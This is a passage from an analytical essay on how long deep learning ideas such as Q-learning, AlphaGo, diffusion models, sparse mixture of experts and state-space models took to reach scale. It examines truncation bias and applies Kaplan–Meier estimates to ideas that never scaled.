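| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, 2017 | No | 5,185 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it. The ratings support a weaker claim, because most of the improvement came before DeepMind dropped the human games. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and network design as Zero and also used human games, was already 1,119 points above Lee. The human games did not keep Master at the human level, since it also learned from self-play. A network that learned only to predict human moves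 did hit a limit, and a self-taught player with the same network design overtook it within a day.

Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied a similar method to three games.

### Re-dating the case

| | DQN | AlphaGo, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output | Expected reward for each action | Probability of each move; likely winner |
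| Training | Q-learning on its own play | Imitation, then policy gradients; results of self-play |
| Planning ahead | None | Tree search |
| Rules of the game | Not given | Given |

DQN and AlphaGo both use the notation Q(s, a), which makes them look more alike than they are. AlphaGo's search computes Q(s, a) for each move by averaging the results of the simulations that passed through that move, not by using the Q-learning update. The AlphaGo paper cites DQN only as one of several successes of convolutional networks, alongside image classification and face recognition.

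The three years from 2013 to 2016 are therefore not the lag of any idea. Each component has its own.

| Component | First published | First major success | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1989 | DQN, 2013 | 24 years |
| Experience replay | 1992 | DQN, 2013 | 21 years |
| Policy gradients | 1992 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 24 years |
| Convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning to judge Go positions | 1994 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 22 years |
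| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 10 years |
| Convolutional network that predicts experts' Go moves | 2008 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 8 years |

In the tree search row, calling AlphaGo the "first major success" is generous, because the strongest Go programs before 2016 already used tree search and played at a strong amateur level. The lag for Q-learning is 26 years, counting to the 2015 results on 49 Atari games.

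Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives 23 years for the same result, apparently counting from a 1992 article on Q-learning, but only two years from the release of the Atari games as a public test. It finds that six well-known advances in AI came an average of 18 years after the algorithm but less than three years after the dataset, and suggests that data may have been the bottleneck. This explanation fits Go poorly, because researchers were already training convolutional networks on experts' moves in 2008, and AlphaGo Zero needed no dataset.

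The large convolutional network running on GPUs is a better candidate for the last missing ingredient. DQN appeared about a year after AlexNet's win and used its code, and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui two years after that. Disbelief probably contributed to the delay as well, because the theoretical warnings about divergence were correct but didn't rule out a method that usually worked. Mnih and colleagues had no guarantee that DQN would converge, but they saw no divergence in their experiments.

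This case is tied to the arrival of GPUs, which also ended the lags for backpropagation and convolutional networks. The three cases are therefore only partly independent evidence of long waits.

### Did learning from experience scale?

AlphaGo reached scale in two senses. Its win over Lee Sedol was as decisive a demonstration as AlexNet's. The approach was also clearly ahead of its rivals if the field is computer Go, since AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs before it played Lee.

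But image recognition and language are much broader fields than Go, and neither DQN nor AlphaGo became the dominant way to build AI. Language models did, and they learn mainly by imitation, although policy gradients now play a large part in training them to reason. Games suit learning from experience unusually well because a computer can simulate them perfectly, the score is always clear, and a program can lose a million times with little harm. Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2017 to apply similar techniques to protein folding, energy use and new materials, but a laboratory can't run physical experiments as fast as AlphaGo Zero played Go, which was 4.9 million games in three days.

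There is a good argument for leaving this case out, because its usual dates belong to different methods and its end date is a victory in a game, whereas the other four ideas took over fields with commercial products. The best reason to keep it is that it is the only one of the five that learned largely from experience. The other four depend on labelled examples or human text, so they provide no evidence about the kind of successor that Sutton and Silver expect. DQN and AlphaGo Zero are better examples of learning from experience than the AlphaGo of 2016, which relied on human games for half of its design.

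On balance, deep Q-learning and AlphaGo belong on the list of deep learning ideas that took a long time to reach scale, but with a corrected lag and a note that they led to a demonstration, not to dominant use. The most consistent figure for the lag is 24 years. The usual list counts convolutional networks and LSTMs from the first publication of the method, and by that measure Q-learning and policy gradients each took 24 years to reach their first major success. Q-learning has still not become the main way to build AI, 37 years after it was first published.

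| Treatment of this case | Mean of the list | Median of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lag, 3 years | 14.8 | 19 |
| Lag from tree search, 10 years | 16.2 | 19 |
| Case left out | 17.8 | 21 |
| Lag from either learning rule, 24 years | 19.0 | 23 |

Under the 24-year figure, transformers are the only one of the five with a lag shorter than 19 years.

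## Whether the lags are shrinking

The five lags, calculated from the usual dates, are 26, 23, 19, 3 and 3 years, in order of start date. The listed lags would get shorter even if ideas took as long to scale today as they did in the 1980s, so the decline is not good evidence that the next idea will scale in three years or less.

### Which ideas a list can contain

A list made in 2020 could include an idea from 2017 only if that idea had scaled within three years. Slower ideas from 2017 were missing because nobody knew yet which of them would succeed. An idea from 1986 had had 34 years to scale, which is longer than almost any lag. Statisticians call this effect right truncation.

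Suppose researchers publish the same number of good ideas every year, and each idea is equally likely to take any whole number of years from 1 to 30 to reach scale. The true average lag is then 15.5 years, whatever year the ideas were published.

| Start date | Lag on the usual list | Share of that year's ideas that scale by 2020 | Their average lag | Average lag on a list made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
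| 1986 | 26 | 100% | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 1989 | 23 | 100% | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 1997 | 19 | 77% | 12 | 15 |
| 2013 | 3 | 23% | 4 | 7 |
| 2017 | 3 | 10% | 2 | 5 |

On the 2020 list, the average lag falls from 15.5 years to two for ideas from 2017, although nothing has changed except how long each idea has had to reach scale. Waiting six more years raises the 2017 average from two years to five. Real lags may have shortened too, but the list would show a fall whether or not they had.

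The list is short of fast early ideas as well as slow recent ones. Support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues published in their modern form between 1992 and 1995, became a standard tool within about a decade. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, found them in wide use in AI papers in every year from 2005 to 2019. They are not among the usual five because deep networks later replaced them, and people draw up such lists by looking for the origins of present-day AI.

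### Six breakthroughs and their datasets

The six advances in Edge's essay on datasets, by the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, seem to show the opposite trend.

| Advance | Algorithm and its date | Algorithm lag | Dataset lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: recognition of spontaneous speech | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 1983 | 14 | 6 |
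| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese | Statistical translation, 1988 | 17 | 0 |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy! | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program matches people on 29 Atari games | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The algorithm lags rise from 10 years in 1994 to more than 20 after 2011, but this trend is also an artefact. The advances span 21 years while the algorithms span only nine, from 1983 to 1992, so the later advances were bound to have longer lags. Researchers had also published fewer learning algorithms before the 1980s, so fewer old ideas were available for an advance in 1994. The two lists cover much the same history, and both include convolutional networks and Q-learning, yet the lags fall when sorted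 by start date and rise when sorted by end date.

Wissner-Gross uses the last column to argue that data was the bottleneck, but his figures can't establish this because he dates algorithms and datasets by different rules. He counts an algorithm's age from its earliest ancestor but a dataset's age from the version that the winning system used. He gives GoogLeNet's design an age of 25 years, although it was new in 2014. He gives Watson's documents an age of one year because IBM had updated them in 2010, although two of their sources, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, began in 2001 and 1971. Using the same rule for both columns would remove much of the gap.

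Engineers also collect data for a particular attempt, so the data is naturally recent. In 2005, Google gathered the 1.8 trillion tokens of text behind that year's translation system, which suggests that the text was easy to get once Google wanted it. In chess, data was not the obvious obstacle, because Deep Blue won mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second, and its 700,000 grandmaster games helped less. The Atari "dataset" was a set of games that DQN played to produce its own training examples.

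Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) directly estimated how much data contributed to progress in image recognition. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred vision systems from the previous decade and divided the credit among compute, algorithms and data using Shapley values, which average the gain from each factor over every order in which the factors could have been added. Compute and better algorithms each accounted for about 45 per cent of the progress, and data for about 10 per cent. Better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months (95 per cent interval: 4 to 25 months), and more than three-quarters of that gain came from using compute more effectively.

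These shares describe progress after ImageNet existed. A shortage that has already ended can't contribute much to later gains, so Wissner-Gross could still be right about the years before 2009. His more general claim, that the right data might enable existing algorithms and hardware to complete standardised human exams within a few years, has held up less well. Language models did pass such exams by 2023, but they used transformers, which didn't exist when he wrote, and their training took far more compute than any run of that time.

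### Four newer methods

Several methods have reached scale since 2020. Each of the four below has at least two reasonable start dates.

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a program adds a little random noise to a picture again and again until nothing of the picture is left. For each pixel x:

xₜ = √(1 − β) × xₜ₋₁ + √β × ε

Here ε is a random number and β sets how much noise each step adds. If β is 0.02, about 36 per cent of the original pixel value remains after 100 steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. A network learns to undo these steps one at a time. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and works backwards.

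Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues built the first diffusion model in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015) and trained it on digits and small photographs. According to *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022), the method couldn't produce high-quality images until Ho, Jain and Abbeel combined it with score matching in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Score matching trains a model to predict which way to nudge a noisy sample to make it more like real data. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) traces the version Ho and colleagues used to 2005.

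Diffusion models then advanced quickly. In May 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reported better images than those of generative adversarial networks, the leading method until then. Stable Diffusion became publicly available in 2022, and *Diffusion Model from Scratch* (2024) calls diffusion models the most popular generative models. The start date could be much earlier than 2005. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces one line of descent to a 1985 paper, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues cite an equation that Paul Langevin published in 1908; starting there would make the lag 114 years.

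Learning from human feedback begins with people comparing two answers from a language model and choosing the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of two points means people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, the researcher Jack Morris writes that, as far as he knows, the method dates from a 2022 OpenAI paper. If so, it had no lag, since ChatGPT came out the same year. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained simulated robots from human comparisons in 2017, and the policy gradients used to adjust the model date from 1992.

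A sparse mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, in some of its layers. A small router picks a few of them to run on each token, so the model can hold far more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. The original mixture of experts, from 1991, divided a task among a few small networks. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the sparse version for large language networks in January 2017. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion on any one token. Most leading models with downloadable weights adopted the design over the following year.

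Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. In training, a program checks their final answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. The underlying learning rule, again the policy gradient of 1992, then makes the text of successful attempts more likely, much as AlphaGo's policy network learned from games it had won. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Two years earlier, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had trained a language model on its own written solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer.

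| Method | End date | Later start date | Lag | Earlier start date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | 2022: Stable Diffusion | 2015: first diffusion model | 7 | 2005: score matching | 17 |
| Human feedback | 2022: ChatGPT | 2017: robots trained from comparisons | 5 | 1992: policy gradients | 30 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2024: DeepSeek-V3 | 2017: sparse version | 7 | 1991: mixture of experts | 33 |
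| Reasoning models | 2024: o1 | 2022: training on own correct solutions | 2 | 1992: policy gradients | 32 |
| Mean | | | 5.3 | | 28 |

Lags have fallen to about a quarter of those for convolutional networks and LSTMs if we use the later dates, but have grown if we use the earlier ones. The later dates give a fairer comparison because the usual list dates convolutional networks from 1989, when a network first had the complete method, rather than from the neocognitron of 1980. The shorter lags are some evidence of faster progress, but truncation limits that evidence, since by 2026 the observed lag can be at most 11 years for an idea from 2015 and four years for one from 2022.

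The sparse mixture of experts is an example of truncation. It came out five months before the transformer, from the same company, and Shazeer helped to develop both. A list made in 2020 would have included the transformer, with a lag of three years, but not the mixture of experts, which took seven years from 2017 to reach its present place. Anyone who used that list to judge how quickly ideas from 2017 reached scale would have counted only the faster of the two.

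### Old ideas and new data

Morris argues instead that the four breakthroughs behind today's language models each came from a new source of data. In his account, deep networks learned from ImageNet, transformers from the text of the web, models trained with human feedback from people's judgements, and reasoning models from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. He argues that the mechanisms behind all four existed by the 1990s. Prediction as a training method goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the reinforcement learning these models use goes back to policy gradients. He expects the next breakthrough to come from another untapped source of data, perhaps video or robots.

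As evidence, Morris describes researchers who spent about a year trying to match BERT with a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer. After hundreds of adjustments, their model did about as well on the same data. Morris infers that a dataset limits what any method can learn from it. The result could equally show that good alternatives are hard to find, since a year's work only matched BERT. He also suggests that without transformers the field might have settled for LSTMs, though these needed much more compute than transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

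The dates don't fit his account of language models very well either. In 2005 Google had 1.8 trillion tokens of text, six times the 300 billion that GPT-3 processed in training 15 years later. Text was already plentiful in 2005, but there was no affordable way to learn from it.

Diffusion models are another awkward case. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in 2015 and Ho and colleagues in 2020 both trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs from 2009, and the 2020 model set a record for image quality on that dataset. New data can't explain that improvement, although the text-to-image products that followed did need huge collections of captioned pictures.

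Compilers, which can serve as verifiers, have existed since the 1950s, but they became useful for training language models only when the models could solve enough problems unaided to earn some reward. The AI researcher Beren makes this point in a blog post, but treats the change as partly an advance in data, because better training data had made the models that capable.

Beren makes a wider claim, close to Morris's, that much of the recent progress forecasters call algorithmic really comes from better data. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese language model from 2025, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but does far better on benchmarks. He credits training data that developers have made to resemble the tests, including questions and worked answers by paid experts. He proposes testing his claim by training the designs of 2022 and 2025 on the data of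 each year, with the same compute, to see whether the newer design or the newer data helps more. He expects the data to help more but reports no result.

An introduction to the post cited Gundlach and colleagues in support. One of the coauthors replied that they do not claim data accounts for the progress they left unexplained. They measure error in predicting text, which may miss much of the effect of better data on task performance. The person who posted the piece then added a correction.

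Morris has better evidence for his claim that the next breakthrough will probably reuse something already published, since all four newer methods did. In a forecast, this shortens the discovery time D, perhaps to zero, but not the lag L, because a published idea can still be 20 years from working.

### Counting every idea

A fair test would start with ideas instead of successes. It would take every idea published in, say, 1990 to 1994 and every idea from 2015 to 2019, and compare the share of each group that scaled within five years:

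share = ideas that scaled within five years / all ideas published in the period

Every idea in both groups has had a full five years to scale by 2026, so truncation can't distort the comparison. The denominator includes ideas that failed or have yet to scale, which matters because the field has grown so much. Suppose researchers published 1,000 ideas in the early period, of which two scaled within five years, and 10,000 in the later one, of which 20 did. A list of successes would show ten times as many fast ideas, although each idea's chance of scaling that fast stayed at 0.2 per cent.

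No published study appears to have run this test on deep learning. The test would need a list of papers that includes forgotten ones, a rule for what counts as one idea, and a definition of scale chosen before looking at the outcomes.

Yao and colleagues came closest to measuring whether the lags are shrinking. They used a program to extract the names of methods and datasets from 122,446 AI papers published between 2005 and 2019. They grouped the methods by the year each was proposed and found that the average number of datasets a method spread to within two years rose over the period.

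But they mined 171,677 method names and analysed only methods that later papers had cited more than once. They traced 5,118 of these to an original paper, so their sample leaves out methods that never caught on. The number of papers and datasets also grew over those years, which would raise the count even if each researcher took as long as ever to pick up a new method. To illustrate the rise, they compared the transformer with large margin nearest neighbour, a method from 2005, but almost any method would look slow compared with the transformer.

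Outside deep learning, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) tracks 113 families of algorithms, averaging eight algorithms each. It is far more systematic than a list of five, but it includes only families important enough to appear in one of 57 textbooks, so it too starts from successes.

Research on "sleeping beauties", papers that go unnoticed for years and then attract many citations, starts with the whole literature. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper's chance of waking falls steeply the longer it sleeps. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) notes that the citation models of the time couldn't predict late recognition, and that the most extreme cases became important in a different discipline from their own. Linnainmaa's thesis on rounding errors fits that description. Most of the usual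 five ideas don't. Researchers were heavily citing the 1986 paper on backpropagation long before AlexNet, for example. Citations measure whether people have noticed an idea, and an idea can be well known for decades before it scales.

### Before and after the demonstration

A lag has two parts, which may have changed at different rates. The first is the time from publication to a result good enough to persuade people outside the original group, and the second is the time from that result to dominant use or mass deployment. The dates below are approximate because people disagree about which results were convincing.

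| Idea | Published | Convincing demonstration | At scale | Years to demonstration | Years from there to scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012: AlexNet | about 2014 | 23 | 2 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2009: handwriting contests | 2016 | 12 | 7 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020: high-quality images | 2022 | 5 | 2 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2017 | 2017: translation and language modelling | 2024 | 0 | 7 |
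| Transformers | 2017 | 2017: translation | 2019 | 0 | 2 |
| Human feedback | 2017 | 2020: summaries that people preferred to human-written ones | 2022 | 3 | 2 |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024: o1 | 2025 | 2 | 1 |

Nearly all the apparent shortening is in the time to demonstration, which is also the measure that truncation biases most. An idea from 2017 that takes 23 years to demonstrate won't be demonstrated until 2040, so it can't be in the sample yet. The time from demonstration to scale shows no clear trend in these seven cases. Computer vision researchers adopted convolutional networks within about two years of AlexNet, as fast as image researchers later adopted diffusion models.

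Larger samples suggest that this second stage has become faster. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used a model as part of their method. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and fell. The peak came after 4.0 years for models released in 2019, 2.9 years for those released in 2021 and 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Across individual models, the time to peak was 27 per cent shorter for each later year of release.

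To address truncation, Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. This excluded few models, since 57 of the 62 had a measurable peak. When she required a longer period of observation, the trend weakened only modestly. The results are still weak for the newest models, because she estimated each peak by fitting a quadratic curve to yearly counts, and a model released in 2023 had only three counts by the end of 2025. A quadratic can pass exactly through any three points, so the fit is no evidence that the peak is real.

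An earlier peak also doesn't necessarily mean faster adoption. If a better model arrives after 18 months and scientists switch to it, the old model's use peaks early even if they adopted it slowly. Trišović thinks replacement by newer models is a natural explanation for the decline, though her data can't confirm it. She tracks individual models, and scientists who already use one language model can switch to another far more easily than a field can change its methods.

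Small improvements to existing systems spread in a similar way. Morris mentions FlashAttention (2022), which uses memory more efficiently, and speculative decoding (2023), which generates text faster. He writes that practically every developer used them by 2025. Reasoning models needed a larger change in training, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months after o1. DeepSeek already had a strong language model, the chips to train it, and problems whose answers a program could check.

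The time from demonstration to scale has therefore probably shortened for methods that build on language models, but this may not hold for every method. The sparse mixture of experts fitted into existing networks and had good results from the start, yet it took seven years to reach scale, partly because routers tended to send too many inputs to some experts and too few to others. Beren lists better balancing between experts among the few real algorithmic improvements of recent years.

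A commenter on Beren's post expects AI to shorten the wait, arguing that if it speeds up AI research significantly, any new paradigms that AGI needs should be a few years away instead of decades. That could shorten both stages, but we can't estimate from past lags by how much, because the cause would be new. So far there is no good evidence that the time from publication to demonstration has changed. If it is still long, the ideas that would show this are in papers from the past ten years that hardly anyone finds convincing yet.

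## Ideas that were published and did not scale

All five ideas on the usual list succeeded, but serious researchers have also backed ideas that still haven't taken over a field. These cases are censored, meaning we know only the minimum lag. If an idea is 12 years old and hasn't scaled, its lag is more than 12 years.

| Idea | Published | Age in 2026 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking networks | 1997 | 29 | Research and specialised low-power chips |
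| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | 12 | Little used as a design |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | 9 | Little used |
| Structured state-space models | 2021 | 5 | In some large language models, alongside attention |
| LeCun's joint-embedding proposal | 2022 | 4 | Research models for images and video |

A unit in a spiking network sends a brief pulse only when its accumulated input reaches a threshold, and the timing of the pulses can carry information. In a 1997 paper, Wolfgang Maass called these the third generation of neural networks. IBM and Intel have since built chips for them.

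The neural Turing machine, from Alex Graves and two colleagues at DeepMind, is a network that learns to write to and read from a separate memory. It learned to copy and sort short lists. The machine didn't scale, but part of the idea did, because it finds an entry in memory by comparing a key with everything stored there, much as a transformer does.

Capsule networks group units into small sets, each representing a part of an object and its position and angle. They did well on handwritten digits but never replaced convolutional networks on photographs, perhaps because they were poorly suited to the available hardware and software, a problem Hooker calls the "hardware lottery".

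LeCun's joint-embedding method turns the visible and hidden parts of a picture or video into lists of numbers, and predicts the hidden part's list from the visible part's. The network therefore doesn't have to guess unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun said in 2024 that his plan would need at least a decade, and probably much longer, to reach human-level AI, so four years without becoming dominant is little evidence against it.

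These start dates are as approximate as those for the ideas that scaled. Hinton had already described capsules in 2011, and in 1993 LeCun worked on a network that compared embeddings of signatures.

### State-space models

State-space models are the hardest of the five to classify. A transformer stores a key and a value for every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. A state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size, the state h, and updates it at each step:

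hₜ = A × hₜ₋₁ + B × xₜ

rₜ = C × hₜ

A sets how much of the old state is kept, B adds the new input x, and C produces the output r. If A is 0.9, an input keeps about 35 per cent of its weight after ten steps. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published S4, the first version practical for long sequences, in 2021.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains why S4 can train faster than an LSTM. S4's matrices A, B and C are the same at every position, so the effect of an input depends only on how many steps ago it arrived. This lets the network process a whole sequence at once, as a convolution. But because it applies the same rule to every token, it can't retain some tokens and ignore others based on their content.

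Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, removes this restriction. For each token, it computes a step size Δ and keeps a share e^(Δ × A) of the old state. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent and a Δ of 3 keeps 5 per cent. The model can therefore barely change its state at a filler word, then clear most of it when the subject changes. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* points out that none of Mamba's three main ingredients was new, and that the selective memory came from the gates of LSTMs and similar networks.

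A state of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers have mostly built hybrids, in which some layers carry a state and others use attention to look up earlier tokens exactly.

### How far the hybrids have spread

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba listed 59 language model releases from 14 families up to 22 September 2026, and 58 of them had a published design. They count any model that mixes mechanisms as a hybrid, including those that mix two kinds of attention. The number of hybrids is smaller if only models with layers that carry a state are counted.

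| Period | Releases | All hybrids | With state-carrying layers | With Mamba layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 25 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2026, to September | 27 | 17 | 9 | 0 |

All three Mamba entries are Nvidia models. The zero for 2026 is slightly misleading because the list has one entry for the whole Nemotron 3 family, dated December 2025, and Nvidia released the largest model in June 2026. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers.

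The other state-carrying layers have names such as Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, and Tan and colleagues class them as linear attention instead of state-space models. The line between the two families is thin. In Mamba-2, an earlier token i contributes this much to the output at token t:

(match between cₜ and bᵢ) × (decay from i to t) × uᵢ

Here c, b and u correspond to a transformer's query, key and value, and the decay replaces softmax. Gated DeltaNet was presented as an improvement on Mamba-2. Its main change is to correct what the state already holds under a key, whereas Mamba-2 only adds to it.

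Tan and colleagues also examined 11 of the highest-scoring models with downloadable weights. Five have state-carrying layers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. These five use about three such layers for every attention layer. All 11 models still use some attention, and none uses Mamba.

These counts come from a hand-picked list, and Qwen models make up six of its nine state-carrying entries for 2026, so the counts partly reflect one company's decision. But other companies are making the same choice. Yandex combined Kimi Delta Attention with full attention in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which it trained from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens. The leading closed models are missing from the list because their developers don't publish the designs.

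The gain is mainly in speed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on its 550-billion-weight hybrid, reports that the model is about as accurate as other open models and generates long answers 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5. The advantage is smallest over Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid, as one would expect if the state-carrying layers account for much of the speed. However, Nvidia made the measurements itself and ran its model on different software from the others.

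State-space models in the strict sense are not in dominant use, since none of the 11 models uses them. The broader family is close to dominant use, with five of the 11 using some form of it. On balance, the family belongs with the unscaled ideas for now, because it has spread as a less compute-intensive part of attention-based models and has not replaced attention. If the test is only whether an idea has reached large commercial models, the family could reasonably count as scaled in 2025 or 2026.

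### The transformer wager

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet that depends on the same judgement. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against him. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Rush gave his reasons in an interview with Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*). S4 was doing well on several tasks, and he wanted to believe that someone like Gu, in a lab with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new. He had also reviewed five years of work on transformers for a talk and concluded that nothing important in the core design had changed. He wondered whether that would still be true after another five years.

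Even so, Rush expected to lose the wager. A company that trains a very large model has to plan years ahead to gather the computing power and build the software, so it avoids major design changes. He thought the hardware lottery could add to this reluctance as chip makers design for the transformer. He called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing.

His argument weakens the claim that spare compute will make the next lag short, because the laboratories with the largest data centres have the most to lose if a training run fails. The hybrids seem to be a compromise, since within five years of S4 developers had replaced about three-quarters of the attention layers in some of their largest models but kept the rest.

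The wager has less than three months left. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave transformers a 98 per cent chance in November 2025, though only 19 people took part. On Manifold the figure was 64 per cent in April 2026. Doubt about the wording may explain some of the gap, since a Manifold commenter asked how hybrids would count. One trader had sold a position against transformers, expecting researchers to mostly abandon the search for new designs and work on reinforcement learning instead.

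Frankle will very probably win the bet, because all 11 open models have attention layers and the term "Transformer-like" is broad. Rush's best chance is a ruling that a model with three state-carrying layers for each attention layer is not Transformer-like. Even then, such models would have to lead on most benchmarks for him to win.

### Including the ideas that are still waiting

The neural Turing machine has gone 12 years without scaling. Recording a lag of 12 years would treat it as if it had now scaled, while leaving it out would discard that evidence. Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The Kaplan–Meier estimate solves it by including each case for as long as it was observed.

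The method moves through the ages at which at least one idea scaled. At each one it counts the ideas that had reached that age without scaling, which are "at risk", and works out what fraction of them scaled then. The share still unscaled after t years is a product over all those ages up to t:

S(t) = product of (1 − number that scaled / number at risk)

The calculation below uses the five usual lags (3, 3, 19, 23 and 26 years) and the ages of the five ideas that have not scaled (4, 5, 9, 12 and 29 years).

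| Age in years | Ideas at risk | Scaled at that age | Multiply by | Share still unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 19 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 23 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 26 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 20% |

The number at risk falls from ten to four between the first two rows because two ideas scaled and the four youngest unscaled ones dropped out. The median lag, the first age at which no more than half the ideas are still unscaled, is 23 years, compared with 19 for the five successes alone. Including the unscaled ideas also lowers the share that scales within ten years from 40 per cent (two of five) to 20 per cent.

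If state-space models count as scaled in 2026, their lag is five years. Seven ideas had reached that age without scaling earlier, so the share still unscaled falls from 80 to 69 per cent, and the share that scales within ten years rises to 31 per cent. The median lag stays at 23 years, but only just, because 51 per cent of ideas are still unscaled after 19 years.

### How much the choice of ideas matters

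The five unscaled ideas are well known and easy to date, but they are not a random sample. Other equally defensible lists lead to very different answers.

| Ideas included | Scaled within ten years | Median lag |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes only | 40% | 19 years |
| Five successes and five unscaled ideas | 20% | 23 years |
| The same ten, with state-space models scaled after 5 years | 31% | 23 years |
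| The same ten, with deep Q-learning's lag corrected to 24 years | 10% | 24 years |
| The original ten and four more unscaled ideas, all over 30 years old | 14% | none |
| The original ten and four newer successes, with lags of 2, 5, 7 and 7 years | 47% | 19 years |

The four newer successes in the last row, counted from their later start dates, are reasoning models, human feedback, diffusion models and the sparse mixture of experts. In the row above, more than half the ideas are still unscaled after 26 years, so that row has no median. Old unscaled ideas are easy to find. The Boltzmann machine that Hinton and Sejnowski worked on in the 1980s would be one.

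Even ten ideas drawn at random would give only a very rough estimate of the share that scale. If two of the ten scaled within ten years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3 to 56 per cent. The even split of five successes and five failures is also artificial, since nearly all the methods that Yao and colleagues found in AI papers must have remained obscure.

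Most of those obscure methods will never scale, which raises another difficulty. Suppose one idea in ten is right and every right idea takes exactly ten years to scale. A complete list would have no median lag, because 90 per cent of its ideas would never scale, even though the right ones all took ten years. A Kaplan–Meier curve combines how many ideas are right with how long the right ones take, and we can't separate the two unless observation continues long enough for the curve to level off. Here only spiking networks remain after 26 years, so nobody can tell whether the last 20 per cent is a lasting plateau or one slow idea.

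The method also assumes that an idea that drops out of the sample at a given age has the same prospects as those that stay in. The neural Turing machine drops out at age 12, so the calculation gives it the same prospects as backpropagation, convolutional networks, LSTMs and spiking networks, the only four ideas in the sample observed beyond that age. All four date from 1986 to 1997. If ideas now scale faster than they did then, the method overestimates how long the younger ones will take. It also underestimates the time needed for any idea that researchers have largely given up on, which may include capsule networks.

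### Leaving out the wrong ideas

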